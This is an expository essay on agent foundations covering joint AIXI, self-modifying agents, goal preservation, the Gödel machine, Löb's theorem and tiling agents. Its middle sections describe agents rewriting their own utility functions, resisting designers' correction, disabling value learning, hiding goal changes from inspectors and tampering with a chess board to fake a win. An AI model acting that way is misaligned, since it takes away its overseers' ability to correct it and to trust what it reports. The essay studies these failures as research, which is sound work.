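In the post announcing his paper with Hutter (2025), Wyeth says he looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent and did not find one. He and Hutter studied the most direct repair, which is to use a universal prior over actions, observations and rewards together, and called the resulting agent *joint AIXI*. Researchers had usually assumed that this repair would fail, and that assumption motivated the version of AIXI with reflective oracles.

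With this change, the agent treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose the agent opens the greenhouse roof, and two equally weighted hypotheses gave that action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. AIXI leaves their weights equal until it sees the result, while joint AIXI immediately raises the weight of the first to 90 per cent. If sunny weather is more likely under that hypothesis, joint AIXI treats its own decision to open the roof as evidence of sunshine, which is a form of evidential decision theory.

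Joint AIXI is still harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none generates its actions exactly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions, and asked whether joint AIXI's predictor would still learn how the environment responds.

It can fail even in a very simple environment, where action 1 always brings a reward of 1 and action 0 a reward of 0. For some infinite series of actions, the probability the predictor gives to the correct reward is below a fixed level infinitely often. If this probability is below 0.9 a hundred times, the predictor gives the whole correct record a probability of less than 0.00003, and that probability approaches zero as the history grows. AIXI's own predictor cannot do this badly. If the environment's program has 10 bits, AIXI's predictor never gives the correct record a probability below 1/1,024. No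 program can generate the harmful series of actions, since the universal prior would then learn the entire history.

Wyeth and Hutter also found a remedy that works in deterministic environments. If the probabilities are rescaled at each step to add up to 1, the probability that the predictor gives to the correct observation and reward approaches 1, whatever the actions are. They think this result is unlikely to extend to environments with chance events, but the question is open.

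Together, the two results show that the missing probability must belong to the end of the history and not to the wrong reward, since rescaling removes the fault. If that missing probability is read as the chance of death, as Martin, Everitt and Hutter suggest, joint AIXI can go on expecting to die in a world that contains nothing dangerous. This is nearly the opposite of the mistake in the anvil story.

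Neither result establishes how joint AIXI would behave in practice. A running agent chooses its own actions and may never produce the harmful series, so Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would learn to act well in reasonable environments. They also did not prove that AIXI would drop the anvil. Like AIXI, joint AIXI plans as if it will take the best available action at every future step. It could predict that an overheated computer will act badly, but its planning would override that prediction, so it could still overvalue switching off the fan. Wyeth and Hutter found it so hard to prove anything about joint AIXI that they considered Hutter's original choice to build a separate universal prior for environments, with the agent outside it, justified.

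## Expected utility for an agent that rewrites its own code

An agent that can edit its own program cannot assume, as AIXI does, that it will always choose the best action later, because an edit changes how it chooses. To decide whether to make an edit, it has to predict what the edited program will choose.

### The problem Yudkowsky could not solve

In 2006 Mikko Särelä, a reader of the SL4 mailing list, wrote to Yudkowsky after watching his talk about recursion, "the most important math problem". Särelä thought one of the unsolved problems was how an AI should change its values, and he offered one idea about when to change them and another about how. Yudkowsky replied on 7 May, in a message kept in Dai's archive of the list, that he had been unable to explain rigorously how an agent that maximises expected utility could rewrite its own program, including the part that does the rewriting.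 He wrote that classical decision theory "barfs on this due to an infinite recursion".

Editing other parts of the code is much easier. The greenhouse computer could compare the expected harvest under two watering rules and install the better one without changing the code that makes the comparison. The difficulty arises when the agent considers replacing that code too.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give a formula for the value of a rewrite that shows where a recursion comes from. At each step, their agent chooses both an ordinary action *a* and the program π′ that will make the next choice. In simplified notation, the value of this pair after a history *h* is

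$$Q(h, a, \pi') = \mathbb{E}_e\left[\,u(hae) + \gamma\, V(\pi', hae)\,\right]$$

$$V(\pi', h') = Q(h', \pi'(h'))$$

Here *e* is what the environment sends back, *u* is the utility of the current step, and γ is the discount for each step of delay. V is the value of letting π′ run from then on. The new program's choice, π′(h′), is again an action and a further program, π″.

To calculate Q, the agent has to predict what π′ will choose. If π′ also maximises expected utility, it chooses by calculating Q for its own possible rewrites, which requires predicting what π″ will choose, and so on. Leaving the code alone does not avoid this, because π′ is then the present program, and its next choice is the result of the same calculation one step later. If the agent makes these predictions by running the code, an hour-long evaluation has to contain another hour-long evaluation.

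If the agent knew which step was last, it could work backwards from there, and the recursion would end. Sometimes the equation can also be solved without simulation. For example, if a program is certain to earn 0.6 at every step and never rewrite itself, and γ is 0.9, then V = 0.6 + 0.9V, so V is 6. The value of a rewrite can therefore be defined despite the recursion. The harder task is to predict the behavior of a program as complicated as the agent without running it. The agent could instead try to prove things about the program, as the Gödel machine does, although Löb's theorem limits how far a formal system can prove that its own proofs are reliable.

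The agent also cannot consider every possible rewrite. A policy must now specify a next policy for every possible history, and there are always more such policies than names for them, just as a set always has more subsets than members. Everitt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose only policies that have names, such as the text of a program, and show that one can assume an optimal policy is among them.

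### A fixed utility function

Yudkowsky was working on a simpler version of the problem, in which "Hume's Guillotine" applies, meaning that the agent's utility function does not depend on facts about the world. The name refers to David Hume's argument that facts alone never imply what ought to be. The greenhouse agent still has to find out how many living plants there are, but nothing it discovers can change the rule that living plants are what counts.

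He admitted that this is false of humans, since people and civilisations change their goals and moral principles as they think new thoughts and learn new facts. He suggested a simplified model in which the agent acts as if a box contains the description of a computation whose result is its utility function. The agent cannot see the contents clearly but can investigate them.

For example, the greenhouse agent might value whichever crop is named in a sealed note. It assigns a probability of 60 per cent to tomatoes and 40 per cent to roses, and it has room for ten plants. Planting ten tomatoes immediately has an expected utility of 6. If reading the note first takes up the space of one plant, the agent can then grow nine of the right kind, for an expected utility of 9. The agent's aim becomes more specific without any change to its code. Yudkowsky considered this complication independent of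 the infinite recursion and left it out of his work for the time being.

### Why an agent might keep its goals

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that an AI's ability to change its goals does not give it a motive to do so. He was replying to the many people who had told him that Friendly AI was impossible because a sufficiently powerful AI could rewrite its code and remove any constraint. He compared their mistake to predicting that a superintelligence will bake giant cheesecakes because it can. As an example, he wrote that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die.

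The argument depends on which goal the agent uses to judge the result. Suppose it can install either a faithful successor or one with a new goal:

| Successor | Achieves of the present goal | Achieves of the new goal | Value by the present goal | Value by the successor's own goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Altered | 2 | 100 | 2 | 100 |

An agent that judges by its present goal installs the successor that keeps that goal. If it instead judges each successor by that successor's own goal, it installs the one with the altered goal, and could score even higher by choosing a goal that is trivial to achieve.

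Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AIs would protect their utility functions from modification, one of several tendencies he expected unless designers explicitly counteracted them. *Model-based Utility Functions* gives a formal version for an agent that rewrites itself only when this strictly increases its expected utility. Such an agent does not change its utility function or its discount, so it does not delude itself by changing them. Everitt and colleagues point out that this proves only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. They looked for a guarantee that covers all optimal policies, since others might still modify the agent.

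### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. They imagined a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. Because of a bug in the interface, the program can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose the program expects an average reward of 0.6 per move if it plays on, and only 0.1 if the rewritten version plays, since that version has no reason to win. Each later move counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The values of all future moves are then:

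| Agent | Utility function used to judge future moves | Program expected to choose them | Value of playing on | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | The present one | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The rewritten one | 6 | 1 |

The *hedonistic* agent types the command. Everitt and colleagues proved that always choosing the constant utility function is optimal for such an agent, whatever its original goal was. In the worst case, the agent then acts only to survive and keep its high score, which makes it hard to stop. It may instead become indifferent to being switched off. The theorem does not determine which outcome occurs.

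The *ignorant* agent is indifferent to the command because it wrongly expects its present program to keep choosing its actions. It might type the command by accident, or make some other change that damages its circuits. Agents designed as if their actions could not affect the agents themselves are typically ignorant in this sense, and AIXI makes the same mistake when it looks ahead in the greenhouse fan example.

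The *realistic* agent rejects the command because it expects the rewritten version to win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent's first program is optimal, every program it later adopts chooses equally well by the original utility function. Because the agent gives every observation a positive probability, installing a successor that would act worse after some possible observation lowers expected utility. An optimal program therefore does not install such a successor, and the same reasoning applies to each successor in turn. The agent may still change its code, for instance to run faster, and its designers do not have to penalize self-modification.

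The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a successor may be programmed to act badly in circumstances that its own actions make impossible. The theorem also concerns only the utility function and the policy, so a realistic chess program might still tamper with the board to display a win.

### Where goal preservation fails or does harm

The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each rewrite will do. The Singularity Institute had already warned that wanting to preserve one's goals does not guarantee success, and considered the missing conditions for success a deep mathematical problem. If a successor would blunder after a one-in-a-million observation, an ideal agent detects the tiny loss in expected utility. An agent whose estimates are accurate only to one part in a thousand may miss the loss and install that successor, even though it wants to preserve its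 goals.

Another assumption is that the environment does not react to the agent's rewrites. Omohundro also discussed exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions, and blackmail shows how this could happen. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to destroy 80 of the greenhouse's 100 plants unless the agent hands over 30. The agent does best to comply, since it keeps 70 plants instead of 20. But if it had openly rewritten its goal beforehand so that it would never comply, the blackmailer would have had nothing to gain from the threat, and the agent would have kept all 100. The new goal is therefore better by the standard of the agent's current one. The proof by Everitt and colleagues excludes such cases, which resemble Newcomb's problem in that the outcome depends on what others can predict about the agent.

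Goal preservation is also dangerous if the designers chose the wrong goal. A realistic agent that values damp soil will resist when they try to make it value living plants, because the corrected version would produce less damp soil. Everitt and colleagues list two similar problems. An agent that learns its values through a process that replaces one utility function with another has a reason to switch the process off and keep its current function. And if its designers make an agent explore more than its beliefs justify, it may rewrite itself to stop exploring.

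The first of these problems limits Yudkowsky's claim that changing goals is separate from self-modification. In the sealed-note example, the utility function is always "whatever the note names", so reading the note serves the agent's present goal. An agent that values tomatoes today and will be given a different goal after reading has a reason to burn the note. The two agents may behave identically until they can edit their code.

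### The case for proof

Even a small chance of error matters if an agent rewrites itself many times. If each rewrite has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of corrupting the agent's goal, the original goal has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 rewrites and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 100,000. Tests that catch 99 errors out of 100 reduce the risk per rewrite to one in a million, but the goal's chance of surviving a million rewrites is still only about 37 per cent.

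In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky looked to computer engineering for something better than tests. A chip may have 155 million transistors, and its makers cannot send out a patch once they have sold it, so engineers prove its design correct. Theorem-proving programs could not do this alone, because the number of possible proof steps grows exponentially. Human mathematicians find their way through much harder problems, but their proofs are informal and sometimes wrong, and nobody can reliably check ten billion steps by eye. Engineers therefore divide the work:

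1. A person chooses the next intermediate result to prove.
2. A complex program finds a formal proof of it.
3. A simple program checks every step.

Yudkowsky suggested that one way an AI might remain "knowably stable in its goals" through many rewrites was to be both inventive enough to design large changes to its code and reliable enough to verify them. He did not develop the idea, and referred readers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine for a related one.

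With proof, the risk of error need not grow with the number of rewrites. If the agent accepts only rewrites that the same correct checker has approved, the millionth is as safe as the first. The checker may have a fault, or the statement it checks may fail to capture the goal, but all the rewrites share this one risk. If that risk is 1 per cent, there is a 99 per cent chance that all the approved rewrites are sound. An agent that replaces its checker loses this advantage unless it can verify the new one.

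The risk from each unproven rewrite may fall as the program becomes more intelligent, because it may also become more careful. If the first rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the goal and each later rewrite has half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2 per cent however many rewrites follow. Nobody has shown either that the risk per rewrite would fall this fast or that it would stay constant.

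Michael Wilson, research director of Bitphase AI, wrote on an AGI mailing list that designers who had to rely on probabilistic methods could reduce the danger in many ways, several of which Yudkowsky had described in *Creating Friendly AI*. But he thought provable Friendliness was better if it was available, and even then he wanted many layers of redundancy "just to be sure".

The LessWrong post *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* objects that a proof of Friendliness may be wrong, applying Yudkowsky's frequent point that an agent should treat even mathematical statements as uncertain. It also predicts that any working AI would have to depart far from the mathematical theory. Machine checking reduces the first risk but does little about the second, since a proof covers only the program and the assumptions in it. For example, a proof that a multiplication circuit is correct does not cover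 a chip that overheats. Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, in which the code does not work as its programmers think, from philosophical failure, in which they built the wrong thing, and proof mainly guards against technical failure.

Researchers also lacked the tools for this work. In its research plan, the Singularity Institute admitted that no programming language both supported proofs of correctness and ran efficiently enough for practical AGI work. One of its smaller projects was to translate Mizar, a large library of formal mathematics, into a format that theorem-proving programs could read. The Institute estimated that a qualified person could do this in six months, and called the translation a crucial step towards systems that understand their own algorithms.

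### Legg's attempt to prove the opposite

In 2006 Legg thought he had outlined a proof that nobody could guarantee an AI's friendliness. In *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, the blogger Artir recalls that the outline did not hold up, but he still suspected that a similar proof might exist. According to jsevillamol's summary of the main argument, in a 2016 comment on the post, proving that an AI is both powerful and safe requires proving that it is powerful, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules this out.

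Artir notes that the outline was independent of Legg's published result about prediction, but that result shows how trying to prove that a program is powerful can run into Gödel's theorem. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* bits must itself have a complexity of about *n* bits. Suppose a reliable formal system could prove that some program has this ability for *n* = 10,000. A short program could then search the system's proofs until it found this one, and run the predictor identified in it. If the search program needs only 1,000 bits, including the axioms and the value of *n*, it is a 1,000-bit predictor with an ability that requires about 10,000 bits. This is impossible, so the system has no such proof.

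As jsevillamol pointed out, however, researchers can prove that an AI is safe without proving that it is powerful. They could assume that it is powerful and prove that it is safe under that assumption. For example, one can prove that the greenhouse controller never opens the valve for more than thirty minutes in an hour, whatever its learning program recommends, without knowing how well that program predicts the weather.

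Yudkowsky's 2006 draft answers a related argument from undecidability. A theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953 implies that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program multiplies correctly. Engineers can still build chips that multiply because they choose designs they can understand. A program could, for example, return the correct product of two numbers unless one of them is an odd perfect number, which is an odd number equal to the sum of its divisors other than itself. In 2006 nobody knew whether such a number exists, so nobody could tell whether the program always multiplied correctly. A designer who wants a reliable multiplier would leave out the exception.

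The designers of a Friendly AI would likewise need only one program whose friendliness they can prove, not a test that works for every program. Yudkowsky compared them to civil engineers, who cannot predict the strength of every possible structure but can design one bridge that holds at least 30 tons, with a margin for error. To show that Friendly AI is impossible, a critic would have to rule out every possible design.

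This reply defeats the general argument, but it does not show that any program is both easy enough to analyse and capable enough to be useful. Artir still saw a large gap between theorems about simple agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and a proof of friendliness for a full AGI. He was more than 86 per cent confident that no reasonable method would be found for making AI safe without confining it, though he later added a note that he had become more optimistic. Yudkowsky accepted that the problem might be beyond human ability, though he thought it more likely that it was solvable but nobody would solve it in time.

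### Whether anyone needs the theory

Some critics thought that AI researchers could do without a reflective decision theory. In their view, ordinary expected utility would be good enough to automate almost every job if anyone knew how to implement it, so people who only wanted to build a capable machine would work on the implementation. The Institute's research plan lends this some support. According to the plan, two commercial designs, Novamente and Self-Aware Systems, already used aspects of programs that model their own behaviour and modify themselves accordingly, although no general theory of such programs existed. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant disputed that AI researchers generally recognised reflection as an important problem.

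Yudkowsky thought researchers might build an intelligent AI without the theory, by accumulating algorithms that worked until the whole system did, even if they didn't know why. Natural selection had produced human intelligence in a similar way, without understanding anything. He worried that researchers would then believe the AI was friendly without good reason, as alchemists believed in their recipes for gold. In a 2007 talk, he said the purpose of his work on stable goals was to be able to build an AI and "have some idea of what will happen as a result".

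People might still get enough assurance by watching the system and correcting it. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel complained that he had never found a clear argument for the Institute's position and had to construct one himself. In his reconstruction, an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly architecture would probably go through a "hard takeoff", a very rapid increase in intelligence. A slower increase would give people time to inspect the system between rewrites. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 per rewrite and they can detect and undo any damage after every hundred rewrites, the chance of corruption between two inspections is only about 1 per cent.

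Goertzel took the problem of stable goals seriously. His blog post *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010) proposes a design for an AGI that keeps its initial goals even as it revises itself and becomes too intelligent for its creators to understand. He called such a system "steadfast", and preferred not to frame the problem as one of provable Friendliness. For a steadfast system, repeated inspection is a weaker safeguard than the 1 per cent figure suggests. If its goals do change, it has as much reason to protect the new ones as it had to protect the old, and may hide the change from its inspectors.

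## The Gödel machine and Löb's theorem

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, published in 2003, requires a proof before every change to its own code. This is close to what Yudkowsky wanted from a self-improving AI. But he thought the design required the machine to prove that its own proofs are reliable, and a theorem of the logician Martin Löb severely limits such proofs.

### How the machine rewrites itself

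In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber divides the initial program into two parts. A problem solver interacts with the environment and may be as simple as an ordinary learning algorithm. A proof searcher runs beside it and looks for better programs. In the greenhouse, the problem solver would be the current watering rule, and the proof searcher would use the computer's spare time to look for improvements.

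The searcher reasons from axioms that the designers write into the program. These cover:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory from one step to the next;
- the initial contents of that memory, including the searcher itself;
- the environment, about which the designers may know very little;
- the rewards, and the costs of computing and acting;
- the goal, in the form of a utility function such as the expected total reward over the machine's remaining life;
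- ordinary arithmetic, probability theory and rules for handling strings of symbols.

Schmidhuber points out that a program can print its own code, so it can reconstruct a full description of itself when it needs one. It therefore doesn't have to store a description that contains another description, and so on.

A rewrite happens as follows:

1. The searcher writes a candidate program, called *switchprog*, into a reserved part of the memory.
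2. It builds a proof line by line. Each line must be an axiom, follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, or record something that the machine has just read from its own memory. No other kind of line can enter the proof.
3. It checks whether the last line is a *target theorem*, which compares switching to the new program with carrying on.
4. If so, and if enough time remains, the machine hands control to switchprog, which may overwrite all the software, including the searcher and its axioms.

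The target theorem has the form

$$u\left[s(t) \oplus (\text{switchbit} = 1),\, Env(t)\right] > u\left[s(t) \oplus (\text{switchbit} = 0),\, Env(t)\right]$$

where *s* is the machine's internal state, *Env* is the state of the environment and *u* is the expected utility. The switchbit is a single bit that starts at 0, and setting it to 1 starts the new program at time *t*. The machine does not have to calculate either utility, only to prove which is higher. Schmidhuber thought it might be easy to prove, for example, that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the short time the change takes.

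The searcher tries short programs that write proofs. In phase *i*, it runs each program for up to 2^i steps multiplied by the program's probability. A 10-bit program with probability 1/1,024 gets one step in phase 10 and 1,024 steps in phase 20. This search is slower than the best proof-writing program by at most a constant factor, but the factor is about 10³⁰ if that program has 100 bits. AIXItl has similar delays built into code that it can never change. A Gödel machine can remove its own delays if it proves that a faster searcher would be better.

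### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* addresses the worry that a machine that accepts the first improvement it finds might miss a better one. He argued that, if the axioms are consistent, starting the program identified by a target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. The proof takes only a few lines because the value of continuing the search already takes into account every switch the machine might make later.

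Suppose the greenhouse computer has 1,000 steps left and its present rule earns 0.6 per step. The searcher tests a program that would earn 0.8 per step, or 800 in total, but never search again. If the present program would find a rule worth 0.95 per step after another 100 steps, keeping it is worth 100 × 0.6 + 900 × 0.95 = 915. The target theorem is then false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. A program that installs the 0.8 rule and continues the same search is worth 935, so the machine could adopt that one.

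The theorem requires the axioms to be true, and consistent axioms can still be false. If the designers describe a pump wrongly in the axioms, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber stressed a different limit, which follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Some rewrites are useful but can't be proved to be, and a Gödel machine has to ignore them even with unlimited time. He also noted that one can construct environments in which the machine never proves any target theorem.

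The theorem does not guarantee that the first rewrite will ever happen. In *AI reflection problem*, a 2011 discussion on LessWrong, one contributor considered a machine with a lever that always gives the maximum reward. The machine can easily prove that it should press the lever forever, and it then does so without ever improving its searcher. In harder environments, the best strategy may be uncomputable or impossible to prove best, and he could find no convincing argument that the search would ever end. Another contributor noted that the machine could not even tentatively adopt RSA encryption without a proof that RSA is unbreakable.

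### Löb's theorem

In October 2004 Yudkowsky described a more specific difficulty on the AGI and SL4 mailing lists. A rewrite may replace the *proof-verifier*, the part of the machine that decides which proofs to accept. He argued that to make this change, the machine must prove that "if the proof-verifier accepts P, then P". Löb's theorem prevents such a proof when the new verifier uses the same axioms as the old one.

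Let T be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □A mean "T proves A". Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves □P → P, then T already proves P. In other words, T can prove that its proofs of P are reliable only if it can prove P anyway.

His proof uses three facts about provability, for any statements A and B:

- If T proves A, then T also proves □A, because checking a proof is a simple calculation.
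- T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- T proves that if □A, then □□A.

It also uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P". Gödel had found a way to construct such self-referring sentences by using numbers as codes for sentences. Now assume that T proves □P → P. Then T proves each of the following:

1. L ↔ (□L → P), from the construction of L.
2. □L → □(□L → P), from line 1 and the first two facts.
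3. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 2 and the second fact.
4. □L → □□L, from the third fact.
5. □L → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □P → P, which is the assumption.
7. □L → P, from lines 5 and 6.
8. L, from lines 1 and 7.
9. □L, from line 8 and the first fact.
10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

Inference compares this proof with a paradox that the American logician Haskell Curry published in 1942. The paradox uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If the sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists. That is what the sentence means, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces truth with provability, so the argument stops harmlessly at line 5 unless T also has line 6.

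If P is a false statement such as 0 = 1, then □P → P means that T never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T could prove this only if it also proved 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. As *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* summarises it, no sufficiently strong theory can prove its own consistency.

### Why an agent cannot approve a successor like itself

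Suppose the greenhouse agent takes an action only if T proves the action safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. A person would probably approve the successor immediately, because it will do only what it has proved safe, so whatever it does will be safe.

To use this argument, the agent must prove, for every action the successor might take, that if T proves the action safe, then the action is safe. These actions include draining the water tank forever. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for draining the tank only if T also proves that draining the tank is safe. An agent whose system proved this for every action would therefore consider every action safe, so an agent with a reliable system cannot complete the argument.

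Even if the agent has already proved that draining the tank is dangerous, it would still have to prove that the successor will never prove the opposite. This amounts to proving that T is consistent.

The agent can still check a particular proof, such as the successor's proof that opening the roof today is safe, and accept its conclusion. But it wants a successor that can act alone in unforeseen situations, so it would have to trust proofs it has not seen. The agent can also approve a successor whose safety does not depend on such trust, for instance one with a separate timer that always closes the valve after thirty minutes. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff later called the difficulty of trusting unseen proofs the *Löbian obstacle*.

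### What the 2004 discussion settled

Goertzel thought Yudkowsky was asking too much of the Gödel machine. He suggested that it had to prove only that if the new verifier accepts P, then either P is true or the old verifier would have accepted it. Dai replied that the purpose of a new theorem prover is to find proofs faster, not to prove more theorems, so the machine would need to prove only that the new prover and the current one prove the same theorems. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because two provers can prove the same theorems whether or not those theorems are true.

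Yudkowsky's answer, also in Dai's archive of the list, was that Schmidhuber's machine has to prove that a rewrite increases expected utility, so agreement is not enough. He imagined a machine whose problem solver keeps pressing a button that gives the machine the equivalent of a nasty electric shock. A rewrite that doubled the solver's speed would preserve its behaviour but make things worse. Similarly, a faster verifier is an improvement only if the decisions based on its proofs are good, and the machine has trouble proving that about itself.

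He suggested that two tests might save the design. The machine would replace its verifier only after proving that the old one would have accepted every proof that the new one accepts. It would judge all other rewrites by their expected utility, assuming that the verifier is correct. But some parts of the machine, such as the connection between the verifier and the rest, would have to stay fixed, so it would no longer be fully self-modifying. He warned that he had not formalised the idea and that it might contain a catastrophic flaw.

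Dai thought that the right axioms would be enough, without any change to the design. The designers could choose them so that the only way to prove a new verifier useful was to prove that it accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, but faster. Yudkowsky asked for the axioms. In a reply in Dai's archive, he wrote that he had never come across a formal system for expected utility, let alone one that covered a theorem prover rewriting itself. A certain shortcut in chess can be proved to always find the same move as a full search, but it seemed to him a whole new kind of problem to prove that a shortcut which sometimes fails is still *probably* useful.

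Dai and Goertzel showed that Yudkowsky's original condition was stronger than necessary for replacing one verifier with an equivalent one, but neither derived an increase in expected utility from that equivalence. *AI reflection problem* revisited the exchange in 2011, and several contributors thought that Dai had solved the problem. One objected that Dai's agent could copy its theorem prover but not the decision rule that allowed the copying. The rule approves actions that are good if the axioms are consistent, but the agent cannot prove that such actions are good without assuming that the axioms are consistent.

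Dai's test also excludes the rewrites that interested Yudkowsky most. He wanted an AI that could weigh the merits of classical and intuitionistic mathematics. Intuitionists do not accept that something exists merely because assuming otherwise leads to a contradiction. A machine that switched from one kind of mathematics to the other would accept different proofs, so it could not show that its old and new verifiers were equivalent.

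Other participants questioned whether a machine should require proof at all. Michael Roy Ames wrote, in a message that Dai archived, that people avoid such paradoxes by accepting a reasonable level of doubt. He wrote that a designed system could make the doubt as small as its designers liked and check its ideas against reality. Most engineers work this way, but Ames gave no rule for deciding when a rewrite has passed enough checks, and small doubts accumulate over many rewrites.

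Goertzel suggested that a system containing contradictions could reach conclusions that nobody could predict from its axioms, though with obvious risks. Yudkowsky agreed that a contradiction should not make an AI believe everything, but in another message kept by Dai, he told Goertzel that believing both P and not-P should always indicate a mistake. He also complained that he had not seen how the Gödel machine chooses which proofs to look for. The searcher's phases are an answer to this, but they only set an initial order. The machine has to prove that a better order is useful before adopting it.

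Paul Fidika thought the problem was a lack of complexity. Suppose a seed AI and its instructions together take 10,000 bits, and the instructions are to print the first 20,000-bit string that no shorter program can print. Any string the AI prints will be wrong, because the AI and its instructions together are a shorter program that prints it. Rewriting its own code cannot help, since the new code also comes from those 10,000 bits. In a reply in Dai's archive, Fidika concluded that a seed AI may need its environment to help choose among rewrites. His example shows that there are tasks no self-contained program can solve. It does not rule out more modest rewrites, such as a faster way of doing what the program already does.

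Ten years later, Fallenstein and Soares reanalysed the Gödel machine in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* and found that the obstacle does apply to it. They treated a machine that carries on unchanged as one that rewrites itself into an identical machine. The machine cannot prove that its axioms are consistent, and if they are inconsistent, it can prove anything. It therefore cannot rule out that carrying on would lead it to a faulty proof in favor of the best possible plan, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

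Schmidhuber had also described a relaxed rule, under which a rewrite only has to be at least as good as carrying on. This does not help much, because the machine would still have to prove that the rewrite is as good as that best possible plan. It can prove this for the lever, which already gives the maximum reward, but hardly for a normal improvement. The machine may still be able to justify some useful rewrites, but not by the obvious argument that its successor will make only changes it has proved to be improvements.

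### The procrastination paradox

Giving the agent an axiom that everything its own system proves is true would not remove the obstacle, because by Löb's theorem the system would then prove every statement, including contradictions. Fallenstein and Soares described an informal version of this failure, which Yudkowsky had named the *procrastination paradox*.

An agent wants a button pressed but does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its later self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will eventually get pressed. Because the agent trusts such proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, and does nothing. It repeats this reasoning at every step, so it never presses the button.

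An agent that uses standard set theory without the extra axiom cannot conclude that its later self will be right, so it presses the button immediately. The Löbian obstacle is useful in this case. Any solution therefore has to let an agent approve good successors without letting it put off its task forever.

The paradox depends on the lack of a deadline. If the agent has to press the button within ten steps, then at the tenth step it cannot rely on a later self to do it. But many goals have no deadline, and an agent that expects to run for a very long time may have little reason to act on any particular day.

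### Tiling agents

In their 2013 draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called their agents *tiling* because each one passes its design and goals to the next, like a pattern repeated across a tiled floor. They showed that an agent can avoid the Löbian obstacle by technical methods, but acknowledged that these methods only partly solve the underlying puzzle.

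The simplest method uses a series of formal systems, each stronger than the last. Let T₀ be standard set theory, and let T₁ be T₀ plus an axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds a matching axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ proves that T₆ is reliable.

After seven such rewrites, the agent's successor uses T₀ and cannot approve any more by this argument. Yudkowsky had already described the problem in the 2004 thread, comparing the declining strength to a telomere, the end of a chromosome that gets shorter when a cell divides. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand rewrites, but each successor would still have to use a weaker system than the agent that built it, which should not be necessary just to make an agent faster.

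A variation leaves the number of remaining levels as an unknown constant, κ. Every agent can then use axioms of the same form, with κ standing for a number one lower than it did for the previous agent. The designers no longer have to choose a number, but each agent still trusts its successor slightly less than it trusts itself.

Fallenstein found an infinite series of systems in which each system trusts the one with the next higher number. Every system proves only true statements, so an agent can use the series to justify an endless sequence of rewrites. Löb's theorem does not apply because no system trusts itself. But the trust covers only statements that a computer can check up to any given time *t*. "The AI never destroys the world" qualifies in a computable world, since a computer could check the first *t* steps for any *t*. "Someone will eventually press the button" does not qualify,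 because no finite number of steps could show that it is false.

Fallenstein and Soares used this series in a simple agent with a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. A more intelligent but untrusted component suggests an action with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent follows the suggestion only if the proof is correct. In the greenhouse, the fallback could be the existing watering rule, and the suggestion could be a new controller. To express the comparison in the required form, Fallenstein and Soares had to discount later rewards so that those far enough in the future have almost no weight.

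All these methods work best when an agent can prove that its successor will achieve the goal. *Tiling Agents* extends them only crudely to uncertain environments. Unlike a proof, a probability may change when the agent learns something new. An agent that is 95 per cent sure that a pump is safe may be only 20 per cent sure after seeing a leak. It therefore cannot simply require its successor to share its present conclusions, and nobody had a general rule for which changes of mind it should accept.

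Limited computing power raises another problem, because an agent that cannot examine every option cannot insist on the best successor. If it accepts any successor that is good enough, it may accept one that is much worse than itself. Yudkowsky thought Schmidhuber's rule of switching whenever the change is an improvement was too loosely specified to solve this problem.

In the online discussion of *Tiling Agents*, a critic argued that there might be 10¹⁰ equally plausible models of a future AI, so work on any one of them would probably be irrelevant. He compared such work to studying how to stop the Chinese economy from shrinking as it changes, since an economy also improves itself. The reply was that an exact model helps people find precise faults, as AIXI had done, and that a list of five important properties missing from tiling agents would already make the work worthwhile. This defends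 the paper as a starting point. *Tiling Agents* itself leaves the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

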